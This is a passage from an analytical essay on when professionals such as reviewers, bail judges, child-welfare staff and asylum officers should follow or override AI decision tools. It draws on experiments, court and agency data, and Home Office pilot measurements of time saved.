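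When their reliance on AI was visible, workers switched answers on 26.2 percent of images, compared with 30.5 percent when it was private, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but got no more of them right, and their extra refusals were no better chosen than random ones. They switched less often even though they all knew the specialist had been instructed to look only for accuracy on this same AI-assisted task. Almog told half of the workers with visible reliance that the specialist already knew about their strong track records, and this made no difference.

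The workers seem to have worried about appearing unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. Among workers who expected the feedback to reveal whether they used AI more than average, 25.8 percent chose confidence, compared with 11.9 percent of the private group.

A simple model in the same paper explains why a worker might knowingly give up accuracy. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in the first answer and κ the probability that the AI is right. Someone who cares only about accuracy switches whenever *p* is below κ, which was 85 percent here. If the evaluator penalises each switch by the equivalent of λ correct answers, the worker switches only when

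*p* < κ − λ

To see how people penalise reliance, Almog had returning workers score 20 profiles of other workers and based part of their pay on their eventual partner's accuracy. The workers gave about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and deducted 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance. Three extra switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. With λ at 0.36, the confidence above which a worker scores better by keeping the first answer falls from 85 to 49 percent. A worker who is 60 percent sure would then score better by keeping it, although the AI is more likely to be right. Workers doing the task may have expected a smaller penalty, but they were right to think that people penalise reliance.

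Other experiments have found the same penalty. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard for a task at work. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) explains that AI reduces the effort and ability a result requires, so observers cannot tell how much the person contributed.

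In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers whose pay depended on the candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who also did not, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. All the evaluators were online participants judging strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among people who know each other.

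The same penalty appears among medical professionals. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, gave 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. The clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 if the description did not mention AI, 4.99 if the doctor used AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 if AI was the doctor's main decision-making tool. Using AI only as a check lowered the rating less than half as much as using it as the main tool. The clinicians marked the doctor down for using AI even though they considered it useful for making accurate assessments. They were volunteers from a single health system and judged the doctor from only a short scenario.

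Patients may react the same way. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the doctor used AI, even for administrative work.

The competence penalty for using AI may fade once most people use it. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, found that engineers who reviewed identical code rated the code's author 9 percent less competent if they believed the author had used AI. According to Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, this penalty came from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler and her co-authors had 447 Microsoft engineers, 98 percent of whom used AI to write code, review four pieces of code each, with a note saying whether the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on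 ratings of competence (d = −0.07), and the result rules out a penalty as large as the earlier one. Some engineers may have overlooked the note, though, which would make a real penalty harder to detect.

If this pattern holds for panels, concern about reputation will discourage the first few users most. The funder's records could also influence reviewers. If Brandt believes that managers read the log, Brandt may override the tool more often to look independent. If the managers admire AI use, Brandt might follow the tool more often to look cooperative. In Almog's model, both distortions lower accuracy.

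### Who answers for a mistake

ICML holds reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they use, and can discipline them for hallucinated content. Copying an invented criticism from an LLM is therefore riskier for a reviewer than ignoring a good suggestion. ICML can penalise poor reviews too, but if the reviewer consulted the LLM in private, nobody else knows what advice they rejected. If software records every recommendation, however, an auditor can later see which correct suggestions the reviewer overrode.

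In the 2023 interviews, an area chair imagined a tool putting a reviewer's sentence in the wrong category and causing a wrong decision, and asked, "Who will be responsible for such a mistake?" Some non-users in the ICML survey thought that relying on an LLM would be an "abdication of responsibility". But 83 percent of the reviewers who used LLMs said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Eleven percent said the LLM had reduced their sense of ownership, and 20 percent said it had increased it. People may, however, be reluctant to disown reviews they have submitted.

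These professionals spoke much less about fear of losing skills or work. Many area chairs worried that relying on automatic summaries would make chairs lazy. One ICML reviewer wrote that giving scientists' role to LLMs would "ruin the profession", a concern more about science than about the reviewer's own job.

### Refusing on principle

Some reviewers would refuse even a tool that never made a mistake. In the ICML survey, they wrote that peer review "is the responsibility of peers, and not machines". Authors who submit a paper are asking for the judgment of other researchers, and they deserve reasons that a researcher holds and can defend. A reviewer who adopts a tool's verdict can repeat the tool's reasons but did not reach the verdict by weighing them, and a more accurate tool would not change that. If a judge sentenced a defendant without reading the file, the defendant would have a legitimate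 complaint even if the sentence was right.

Peer review also depends on reciprocity. One reviewer hoped that the people judging their papers had read them and formed their own opinions, and thought it only fair to do the same for others. If every reviewer made an exception whenever a tool seemed good enough, nobody's papers would be read that way.

A good reply is that even if authors deserve a person's own judgment, a reviewer can use help and still provide it. Human reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that the researchers had inserted, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find certain flaws. A reviewer who forms an opinion and then asks a tool to look for errors still has their own reasons for the verdict, and those reasons may be better. When a reviewer refuses that check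 on principle, the author bears the consequences of any error that goes unnoticed.

Authors also disagree about what kind of review they want. When ICML let them choose, authors required reviewers to avoid LLMs for 29 percent of main-track papers and allowed limited use for the other 71 percent. These choices reflect their wishes imperfectly, because authors who required the ban had to be willing to follow it in their own reviewing, and the limited use excluded judging the paper. But the choices weaken the argument from reciprocity, since many authors were willing to accept some AI assistance in reviews of their own work.

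The reply is convincing for an error check made after the reviewer has reached a view. It is much less convincing for a suggested score shown before the reviewer opens the file, because the reviewer may not be able to tell whether they reached the score by reasoning or found reasons to justify it. One ICML reviewer who had used an LLM admitted that it may sometimes have changed their final judgment.

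Many objectors seem to accept LLM help with some reviewing tasks but not with assessing the paper. Kim and colleagues asked which uses a conference should allow if reviewers could be trusted to follow the rules. No more than 6.7 percent of any group, including non-users, rejected LLMs for every reviewing activity. But up to 27.9 percent of a group answered "none" when asked which aspects of a paper an LLM could help to assess. A funder can therefore expect some reviewers to accept help with wording or background reading but to refuse a suggested score, however accurate it becomes.

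## When overriding the tool helps and when it harms

Reviewers who don't object to the tool on principle still have to decide whether to follow its advice on each file. Overriding it makes a correct decision more likely only if the reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks, and that information is strong enough to outweigh the reviewer's errors in using it.

Suppose the funder's tool recommends rejecting 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. At conferences, Brandt sometimes hears about successful pilot studies that finished too late to go into an application. Brandt hears such news about 12 of the 20 applications that the tool is wrong to reject, and about 8 of the 80 that it is right to reject. If Brandt overrides the tool every time there is such news, that corrects 12 errors and creates 8, so 84 of the 100 decisions are right instead of 80.

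Now suppose Brandt also acts on gossip. Brandt again hears something good about 12 of the 20 applications that deserve funding, but also about 24 of the 80 that do not. If Brandt overrides the tool on all 36, only 68 of the 100 decisions are right. The gossip carries some information, because a good project is twice as likely as a poor one to attract it, but the tool's advice carries more.

If κ is the probability that the tool is right, an override makes a right decision more likely when

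(share of the tool's wrong recommendations where the evidence appears) ÷ (share of its right ones where it appears) > κ ÷ (1 − κ)

For a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 4. The pilot studies exceed this, at 60 ÷ 10 = 6, but the gossip does not, at 60 ÷ 30 = 2. If the tool were right about 90 of the 100 applications, the right-hand side would be 9, and Brandt should follow the tool even after hearing about a successful pilot. Reviewers therefore need stronger evidence to override a more accurate tool.

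The evidence also has to be new. If the application describes the pilot study and the tool has weighed it properly, the 80 percent already reflects it, and Brandt would be counting it twice. The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a funder thought missing a good project was twice as bad as funding a poor one, the right-hand side would halve, and news of a pilot would then justify overriding even the better tool. Two reviewers who agree about the odds can therefore still disagree about whether to override the tool, because they may differ on how bad each mistake is.

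### How often bail judges' overrides help

Bail decisions are a good test of whether experts meet this condition, because the law gives judges a narrow aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk, mostly from their criminal history and current charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of 37,855 cases. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

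The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who merely preferred to release fewer people would not look like a better forecaster. Their measure is

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

For example, the algorithm recommended release for just over 80 percent of defendants, and the researchers estimate that 13.8 percent of them would commit misconduct if released. A judge who released the same share of defendants and saw 16 percent of them commit misconduct would do 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

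Nobody can observe the algorithm's rate directly. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, no evidence shows which decision was right. A grant panel has the same problem with the projects it rejects.

The researchers got around this by using the court's rota. Judges took turns in a court that never closed, so the judge a defendant faced depended largely on the time of arrest. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it works much like a lottery, though nobody designed it as one. Judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. If one judge released 80 percent of low-scoring defendants and another released 98 percent, the lenient judge's results show much of how the people the strict judge detained would have behaved if released. The researchers plotted misconduct rates against release rates and extended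 the line to a release rate of 100 percent.

This works well for bail because 83 percent of defendants were released before trial, so the line needs only a short extension. A funder that supported one application in seven could also assign files at random, but it would have to extend the line so far that the answer would be mostly guesswork.

Most judges' overrides did harm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, and they report the same split in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted. They also estimate that judicial discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although this estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

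Luck alone does not explain these differences, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The algorithm was also not especially hard to beat. When the researchers replaced it with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent. But these comparisons are all with an algorithm acting alone, so they do not show whether the judges would have decided better or worse without any tool.

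Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other professions. Hiring managers who most often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires, and when doctors departed from the guidelines for one heart condition, they usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

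### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others. Only a career in law enforcement predicted whether a judge would beat it, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to do so. Years of experience, gender, race, party and a law degree were not predictive.

The two groups used the facts that went into the algorithm in almost the same way, but differed over facts outside it. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people about whom court staff had noted a particular concern, although both facts predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while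 the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it fits the numerical example, because the weaker judges were acting on irrelevant information, like the gossip in that example.

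Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much better information for correcting their tool. In August 2016 the county introduced software that scores calls to its child-abuse hotline from 1 to 20, and staff decide which calls to investigate. The software labels the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, which staff can decline only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, a fault put wrong inputs into some scores, often a zero in place of a real record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and checked what staff had decided in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

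Staff investigated 66 percent of all calls with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations mostly supported these choices. The agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

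Even so, staff followed most of the mistaken mandatory labels. The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because staff could hear the call and look up the same records the software had misread. This is good evidence that people can correct bad data, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a tool has made a poor prediction from good data. Brandt could likewise catch a wrong sample size in an AI-written summary, but only with the application open.

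The Allegheny staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another analysis of child-abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for doubt. Less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job without them. If the ability to catch errors comes from unaided practice, an institution could lose it gradually as staff leave.

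A randomised trial suggests that a tool can help people even when they don't simply follow it. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child-protection agency that let workers see an algorithm's score for a randomly chosen group of families. When workers had the score, they investigated fewer of the families it rated high-risk and more of those it rated low-risk. Yet harm to children fell, and so did racial disparities. Notes of the workers' discussions show that they spent more time on topics the algorithm did not cover. They may have done better because they relied on the score for the recorded history and looked for what it missed.

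College advisers also seem to use information that an algorithm does not have. Georgia State University took part in a trial of a programme that combined automated warnings about struggling students with frequent meetings. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 5,269 meetings between five advisers and students in the programme. The advisers could choose from 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling.

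The researchers tested whether an adviser's choice of help was related to a student's later results after accounting for everything in the university's data. There should be no relationship if the help had no effect and advisers chose at random among students with identical data. The researchers found a relationship for five kinds of help, which made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that were not in the data.

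Schechtman and colleagues describe this help as plausibly "expertly targeted", and stress that their test is necessary but not sufficient. Help that benefits every student equally would also pass, even if advisers gave it at random. The researchers did not have the risk predictions the advisers saw, so they could not examine overrides of particular warnings. The programme raised grades and graduation rates at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit. Skilled advisers are one possible reason for the difference.

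### Overrides that serve another aim

An override can look like an error because the reviewer is pursuing a goal that the tool leaves out. Judges in Virginia received risk scores that predicted whether people convicted of felonies would offend again. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences but produced no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically.

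The clearest pattern, reported in Stevenson and Doleac's earlier working paper (2019), was that judges were consistently lenient to young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. The judges may therefore have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more, but a table of right and wrong predictions would count their leniency as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have exaggerated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

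This leniency had a drawback. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly reduced imprisonment overall, though it lengthened young people's sentences. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. This resembles the loss of trust found in experiments on algorithm aversion, but the judges might equally have concluded that a score based largely on age was of little use to them.

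Reviewers may also override a tool to protect themselves. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a bail judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have behaved well. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to be harsher than the predicted risk warrants.

A change in Kentucky's law shows how strong this motive might be. Judges there already had a prediction of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation should have made no difference if judges cared only about information.

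The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had not looked at the risk level before and now had to. To account for this, Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. The recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in these borderline cases.

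The change also affected people who were obviously low risk because they were charged with a misdemeanour and had no risk factors. Before the recommendation, judges required money bail from about a third of them. Afterwards that share fell by about 15 percentage points, although judges could have learned little from the "low risk" label. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if things go wrong. Judges may also have felt some duty to follow the legislature. On either explanation, much of their earlier severity did not come from private information about the defendant.

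### Why discretion narrows some racial gaps and widens others

The Kentucky recommendation was the same for everyone with the same score, but in an earlier draft, Albright (2024) found that it increased lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was 10 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

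Megan Stevenson, the economist who first studied the Kentucky law, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. Albright's results point mainly to another cause. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everybody. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. A judge who ignores the recommendation in every case treats defendants alike, but if more of them are Black than in other courtrooms, the state as a whole ends up with a racial gap. The estimate of the remaining difference is too imprecise to rule out that individual judges also treated Black and white defendants differently.

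In Allegheny County, discretion had the opposite effect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the software would have made alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families were investigated, while the gap with the staff's judgment was 9 percent. The main findings held when Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with corrected data from the county in an *Extended Analysis*.

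De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found no significant change in racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues instead compared the staff's decisions with those of a hypothetical county that followed the algorithm. Both results can be true if the staff prevented the algorithm from widening an existing gap.

Kentucky and Allegheny differ partly in where the racial gap came from. If Kentucky's judges had always followed the new rule, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the judges' departures widened it. In Allegheny, the larger gap was in the algorithm's own output, and departures had more room to reduce it. Virginia was closer to Allegheny in this respect. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019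 simulations suggest that full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities. In the courts that seemed to use the scores most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants.

The reasons for overriding differed too. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the Allegheny research, describes a worker who looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the child's situation. That reason concerned the particular family, and if old convictions are more common among Black parents, ignoring them will narrow the gap. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the telephone. Albright conjectures that the recommendation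 may have offered the judges, who were elected, less political protection in racially mixed counties.

However, the effect of overriding the tool can vary among judges within the same institution. In the mid-Atlantic city, all the judges worked under the same rules with the same algorithm. About a third of them produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, and the rest did not. The judges who made more accurate decisions also tended to make fairer ones.

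That measure is more demanding than the one used in Allegheny. A smaller gap in investigation rates is an improvement if the algorithm exaggerated the risk to Black children, but it could be a harm if some of the children whom staff left out of investigations needed protection. If a funder found that its reviewers had narrowed a gap between universities, it would also need to know how the projects turned out before it could judge whether the change was an improvement.

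### What people add to newer AI

The tools in these courts and agencies are now outdated. Kentucky's was a checklist of twelve questions, and Allegheny's original model learned from records that ended in 2014. People could outperform them with easily found information, such as what a caller had said on the phone or what an officer had written in a report. Language models can read both, and *ComplLLM* (2026) trains them to search written material for useful signals that the person deciding has missed. A current tool can therefore use much of what once counted as private information, if the institution supplies it.

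Recent research gives little reason to expect complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. *ComplLLM* cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) says that a substantial body of experiments typically fails to find complementarity.

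Almog's freelancers and the people who judged used-car prices fit this pattern, since both groups would have done better by never overriding the AI.

But these tasks gave people almost no chance to meet the condition for a good override. A freelancer looking at a blurred image has no inside knowledge of it, so the experiment tests only whether the freelancer sees better than the AI. Overrides may work better where people have knowledge of their own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* cites a 2024 study in which human and AI predictions each contained information that the other lacked. Someone still has to combine the two sensibly, which most of the bail judges failed to do.

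A reviewer working with the AI may do worse than the AI alone but still better than the reviewer alone. If the law or the funder's rules require a human decision, the useful comparison is between aided and unaided reviewers. Failing to beat the AI is then a reason for reviewers to override less often, not a reason to take the tool away. Brandt's best grounds for overriding a tool that reads the whole application are facts from outside the application, such as a pilot study that finished last week or a key collaborator who has just left the project. Brandt will have such facts for only a few files in a season.

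## What refusal costs in time

On files where Brandt has no private information, the main drawback of closing the tool's window may be lost time. The loss is hard to estimate because people spend some of the time a tool saves on checking its work, and they often misjudge how much time they have saved.

### The Home Office pilots

In 2024 the UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, tried to measure how much time two AI tools save. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a chat-style search assistant that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Neither recommends a decision. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officers who had a tool with those who did not.

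| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average saving per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would continue | 65% | 54% |

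The 23 minutes saved were 32 percent of the time spent reviewing the transcript, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the officer was writing the decision.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its standards with and without each tool. It did not publish the sample size, so a small change in quality could have gone undetected.

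In the survey, 77 percent of those who used the summaries said a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information. Some officers told interviewers that they saved very little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its statements came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. A few users of the search tool saw no advantage over searching the official notes themselves.

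The time savings are uncertain. Officers logged their own times, and those with a tool knew it was supposed to make them faster. The Home Office chose offices that were available and describes no random assignment, so the officers with the tools may have been quicker to begin with. The comparison groups were also small. If one officer in a group of 15 took an hour longer over each transcript than the others, that alone would raise the group's average by four minutes.

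The survey figures for the summary tool come from very few people. Only 26 of its 60 users replied in the first phase, and 17 of those officers (65 percent) wanted to continue using it. Six of the 45 users replied after the second phase, and the Home Office left their answers out. The search tool had a much higher response rate. Of its 50 users, 39 replied and 21 wanted to keep using it.

The 23 minutes also exclude the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before the officers saw it. The specialists withdrew 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, so the officers worked from better summaries than the tool produced by itself.

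### The tools in 2026

Both tools are now in general use. The search tool had reached every asylum unit by July 2025. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said in a parliamentary answer, *Asylum*, that the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. A month before the launch, Norris was still quoting the pilot figures of 23 and 37 minutes.

Many officers did not use the policy search tool when it first became available. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the government's borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), cites a July 2025 survey of 252 officers, in which 56 percent had not used any AI tool for interviews or decisions and 38 percent had used the search tool. Managers blamed low awareness on the simultaneous launch of Microsoft's Copilot, which officers were not allowed to use for this work. About 22 percent of all respondents agreed that AI tools had made them more productive,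 15 percent disagreed, and most of the rest said the question did not apply to them.

Specialists no longer read every summary. The campaign group Open Rights Group estimates in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of those produced between April and July. Of the 203 they checked, 22 percent failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed. These rates are not strictly comparable with the pilot's 9 percent. The new marking form scores whether a summary leaves out important facts, but a low score on that point cannot make the summary fail (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*).

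The national figures show no sign that the tools save time. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42 percent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 percent. This does not mean that the tools slowed anyone down, because staffing and the number of claims also affect these figures. Tuckett reports that the backlog had already fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, which left fewer cases to decide.

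### When checking uses up the saving

What a reviewer gains from a tool is

net saving = time the tool saves − time spent checking its output

Suppose Brandt decides asylum claims and takes 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary, or 49 with one. Twelve statements in the summary matter to the claim, such as the date of an arrest or the name of a political party, and Brandt wants to confirm them all. Without page references, it takes two minutes to find each one in a 50-page transcript. Checking adds 24 minutes, so Brandt finishes a minute later than without the summary. If the summary gave page numbers and each check took 30 seconds, checking would add only 6 minutes and Brandt would save 17 minutes overall.

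The 49 minutes that officers took in the pilot presumably include some checking, so the example applies to a reviewer who checks more than they did. Extra checking may now be sensible, since specialists no longer remove the faulty summaries first.

Whether so much checking is worthwhile depends on how often it finds a fault. If 9 percent of summaries are faulty and Brandt catches every one, each faulty summary found takes about four and a half hours of checking. At a failure rate of 22 percent, it takes a little under two hours. Spending that much time seems reasonable when a mistake could send someone back to persecution, but a funder might not think it worthwhile for correcting minor errors in grant summaries.

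Checking the statements in a summary also cannot reveal omissions. To find those, Brandt has to read the transcript, and Norris told Parliament that officers must read all the evidence in any case. Illingworth concludes that officers save the 23 minutes only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

The 23 minutes saved may not all have come from reading less. Officers in the pilot said the summary reminded them what a claim was about, and a reader who already knows the outline of a long document may get through it faster without skipping anything. But the Home Office did not record how much of each transcript the officers read, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from reading less.

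Reviewers who refuse a tool because they distrust it would probably check its output more than willing users do. They would then lose less time by refusing than the average saving suggests, and a reviewer who would check everything might lose none.

### A panel of ten

In a hypothetical asylum unit, ten officers each spend 30 hours a week on cases. A case takes five hours without AI and four with both tools. The one-hour saving is the sum of the savings in the two pilots, which is a generous assumption because the Home Office tested the tools separately. At these rates, an officer decides 6 cases a week without AI and 7.5 with both tools.

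| Officers using the tools | Cases decided a week | Share of cases with an aided officer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0% |
| Six | 69 | 65% |
| All ten | 75 | 100% |

When four officers refuse AI assistance, the unit loses six cases a week if each of them would have saved a full hour per case. The loss is little more than one case a week if they would have checked its output so thoroughly that they saved only 15 minutes per case.

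The table also assumes that officers take a new case whenever they finish one. The six aided officers are 60 percent of the staff, but they decide 45 of the 69 cases, or 65 percent. In general,

aided share of cases = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

where *s* is the aided share of staff and *r* is how many cases an aided officer decides in the time an unaided one decides a single case. Here *r* is 1.25. If the tools halved the time per case, *r* would be 2 and the six officers would decide 75 percent of the cases. A unit that knows only how many of its staff use a tool will therefore underestimate how many claimants it affects. The faster the tool makes its users, the larger the underestimate, even if nobody else starts using it.

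If managers instead give every officer the same number of cases, the unaided officers work longer hours. To decide 69 cases a week, each officer must take 6.9, which takes an aided officer 27.6 hours and an unaided one 34.5, so the unaided officers work overtime. If the unit needs only 60 decisions, everyone takes six, and the aided officers have six hours left for harder cases or more careful checking. Academic conferences are usually closer to this second case, since each reviewer has an assigned set of papers and the conference gains no extra reviews when one of them finishes early.

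Managers could also expect every officer to work as fast as the aided ones. An unaided officer would need 37.5 hours to decide 7.5 cases. An aided officer who fell behind could catch up by checking less, so a target meant to secure the time saving might also encourage complacency. The Home Office raised its officers' productivity targets in July 2025, although Tuckett does not connect this with the AI tools. In Tuckett's survey, 86 percent of officers disagreed that the targets were at the right level, and 84 percent thought senior managers cared more about the quantity of their work than its quality.

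Some ICML reviewers told Kim and colleagues that some of their use of language models may have been inappropriate. Many of them said they had relied on the models more than they intended because they had too many reviews.

### What reviewers think they save

In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 76.3 percent of ICML reviewers who used a language model reported that it reduced the time they spent reviewing, and 12.5 percent reported that it increased it. Two-thirds reported less effort, and 10.9 percent reported more. Area chairs who used the models gave similar answers. The trial at the same conference did not record how long reviews took, so these reports cannot be compared with measured times.

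The reports are some evidence that checking the model's output need not use up all the time it saves. About 84 percent of these reviewers also said they read and verified the output very or extremely carefully, so at least 60 percent must have claimed both to check carefully and to save time.

But people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with small tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. One group of participants predicted that a chatbot would cut the average time by 55.7 seconds, from 99 to about 43. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to do the tasks with or without the chatbot. Those who used it were 7.5 seconds faster on average, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. On the easier half of the tasks, they were 10 seconds slower.

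The participants predicted their unaided times quite accurately but overlooked the work of using the chatbot. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and reading the answer took another 38. Experience did not correct this mistake. In a further experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI believed more strongly than others that it saved time, and they chose it for 44.5 percent of the next tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for the others.

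Reviewers may overestimate how much time AI saves them, partly because using it feels easier. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, participants reported less effort with AI but took just as long.

Reviewing a paper takes hours, so a minute spent writing a prompt matters much less than it does when doing a sum. The ICML reviewers are therefore more likely to have saved time than the people in these experiments. But AI doesn't always save time on longer tasks. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed professional software developers by 19 percent, contrary to expectations. The ICML figures are reasonable evidence that many reviewers found the models helpful, but they don't show how many hours a conference would gain if the remaining reviewers used AI too.

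### Timing radiologists

Breast screening offers better measurements of time, because software can record when a radiologist opens an examination and when they enter a score. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a preliminary comparison from Singapore, found that readers with AI assistance were faster at every level of seniority.

| | Seconds per mammogram without AI | Average saving with AI |
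|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 70.0 | 19.7 |
| Senior residents | 58.2 | 8.1 |
| Consultants | 81.0 | 10.4 |

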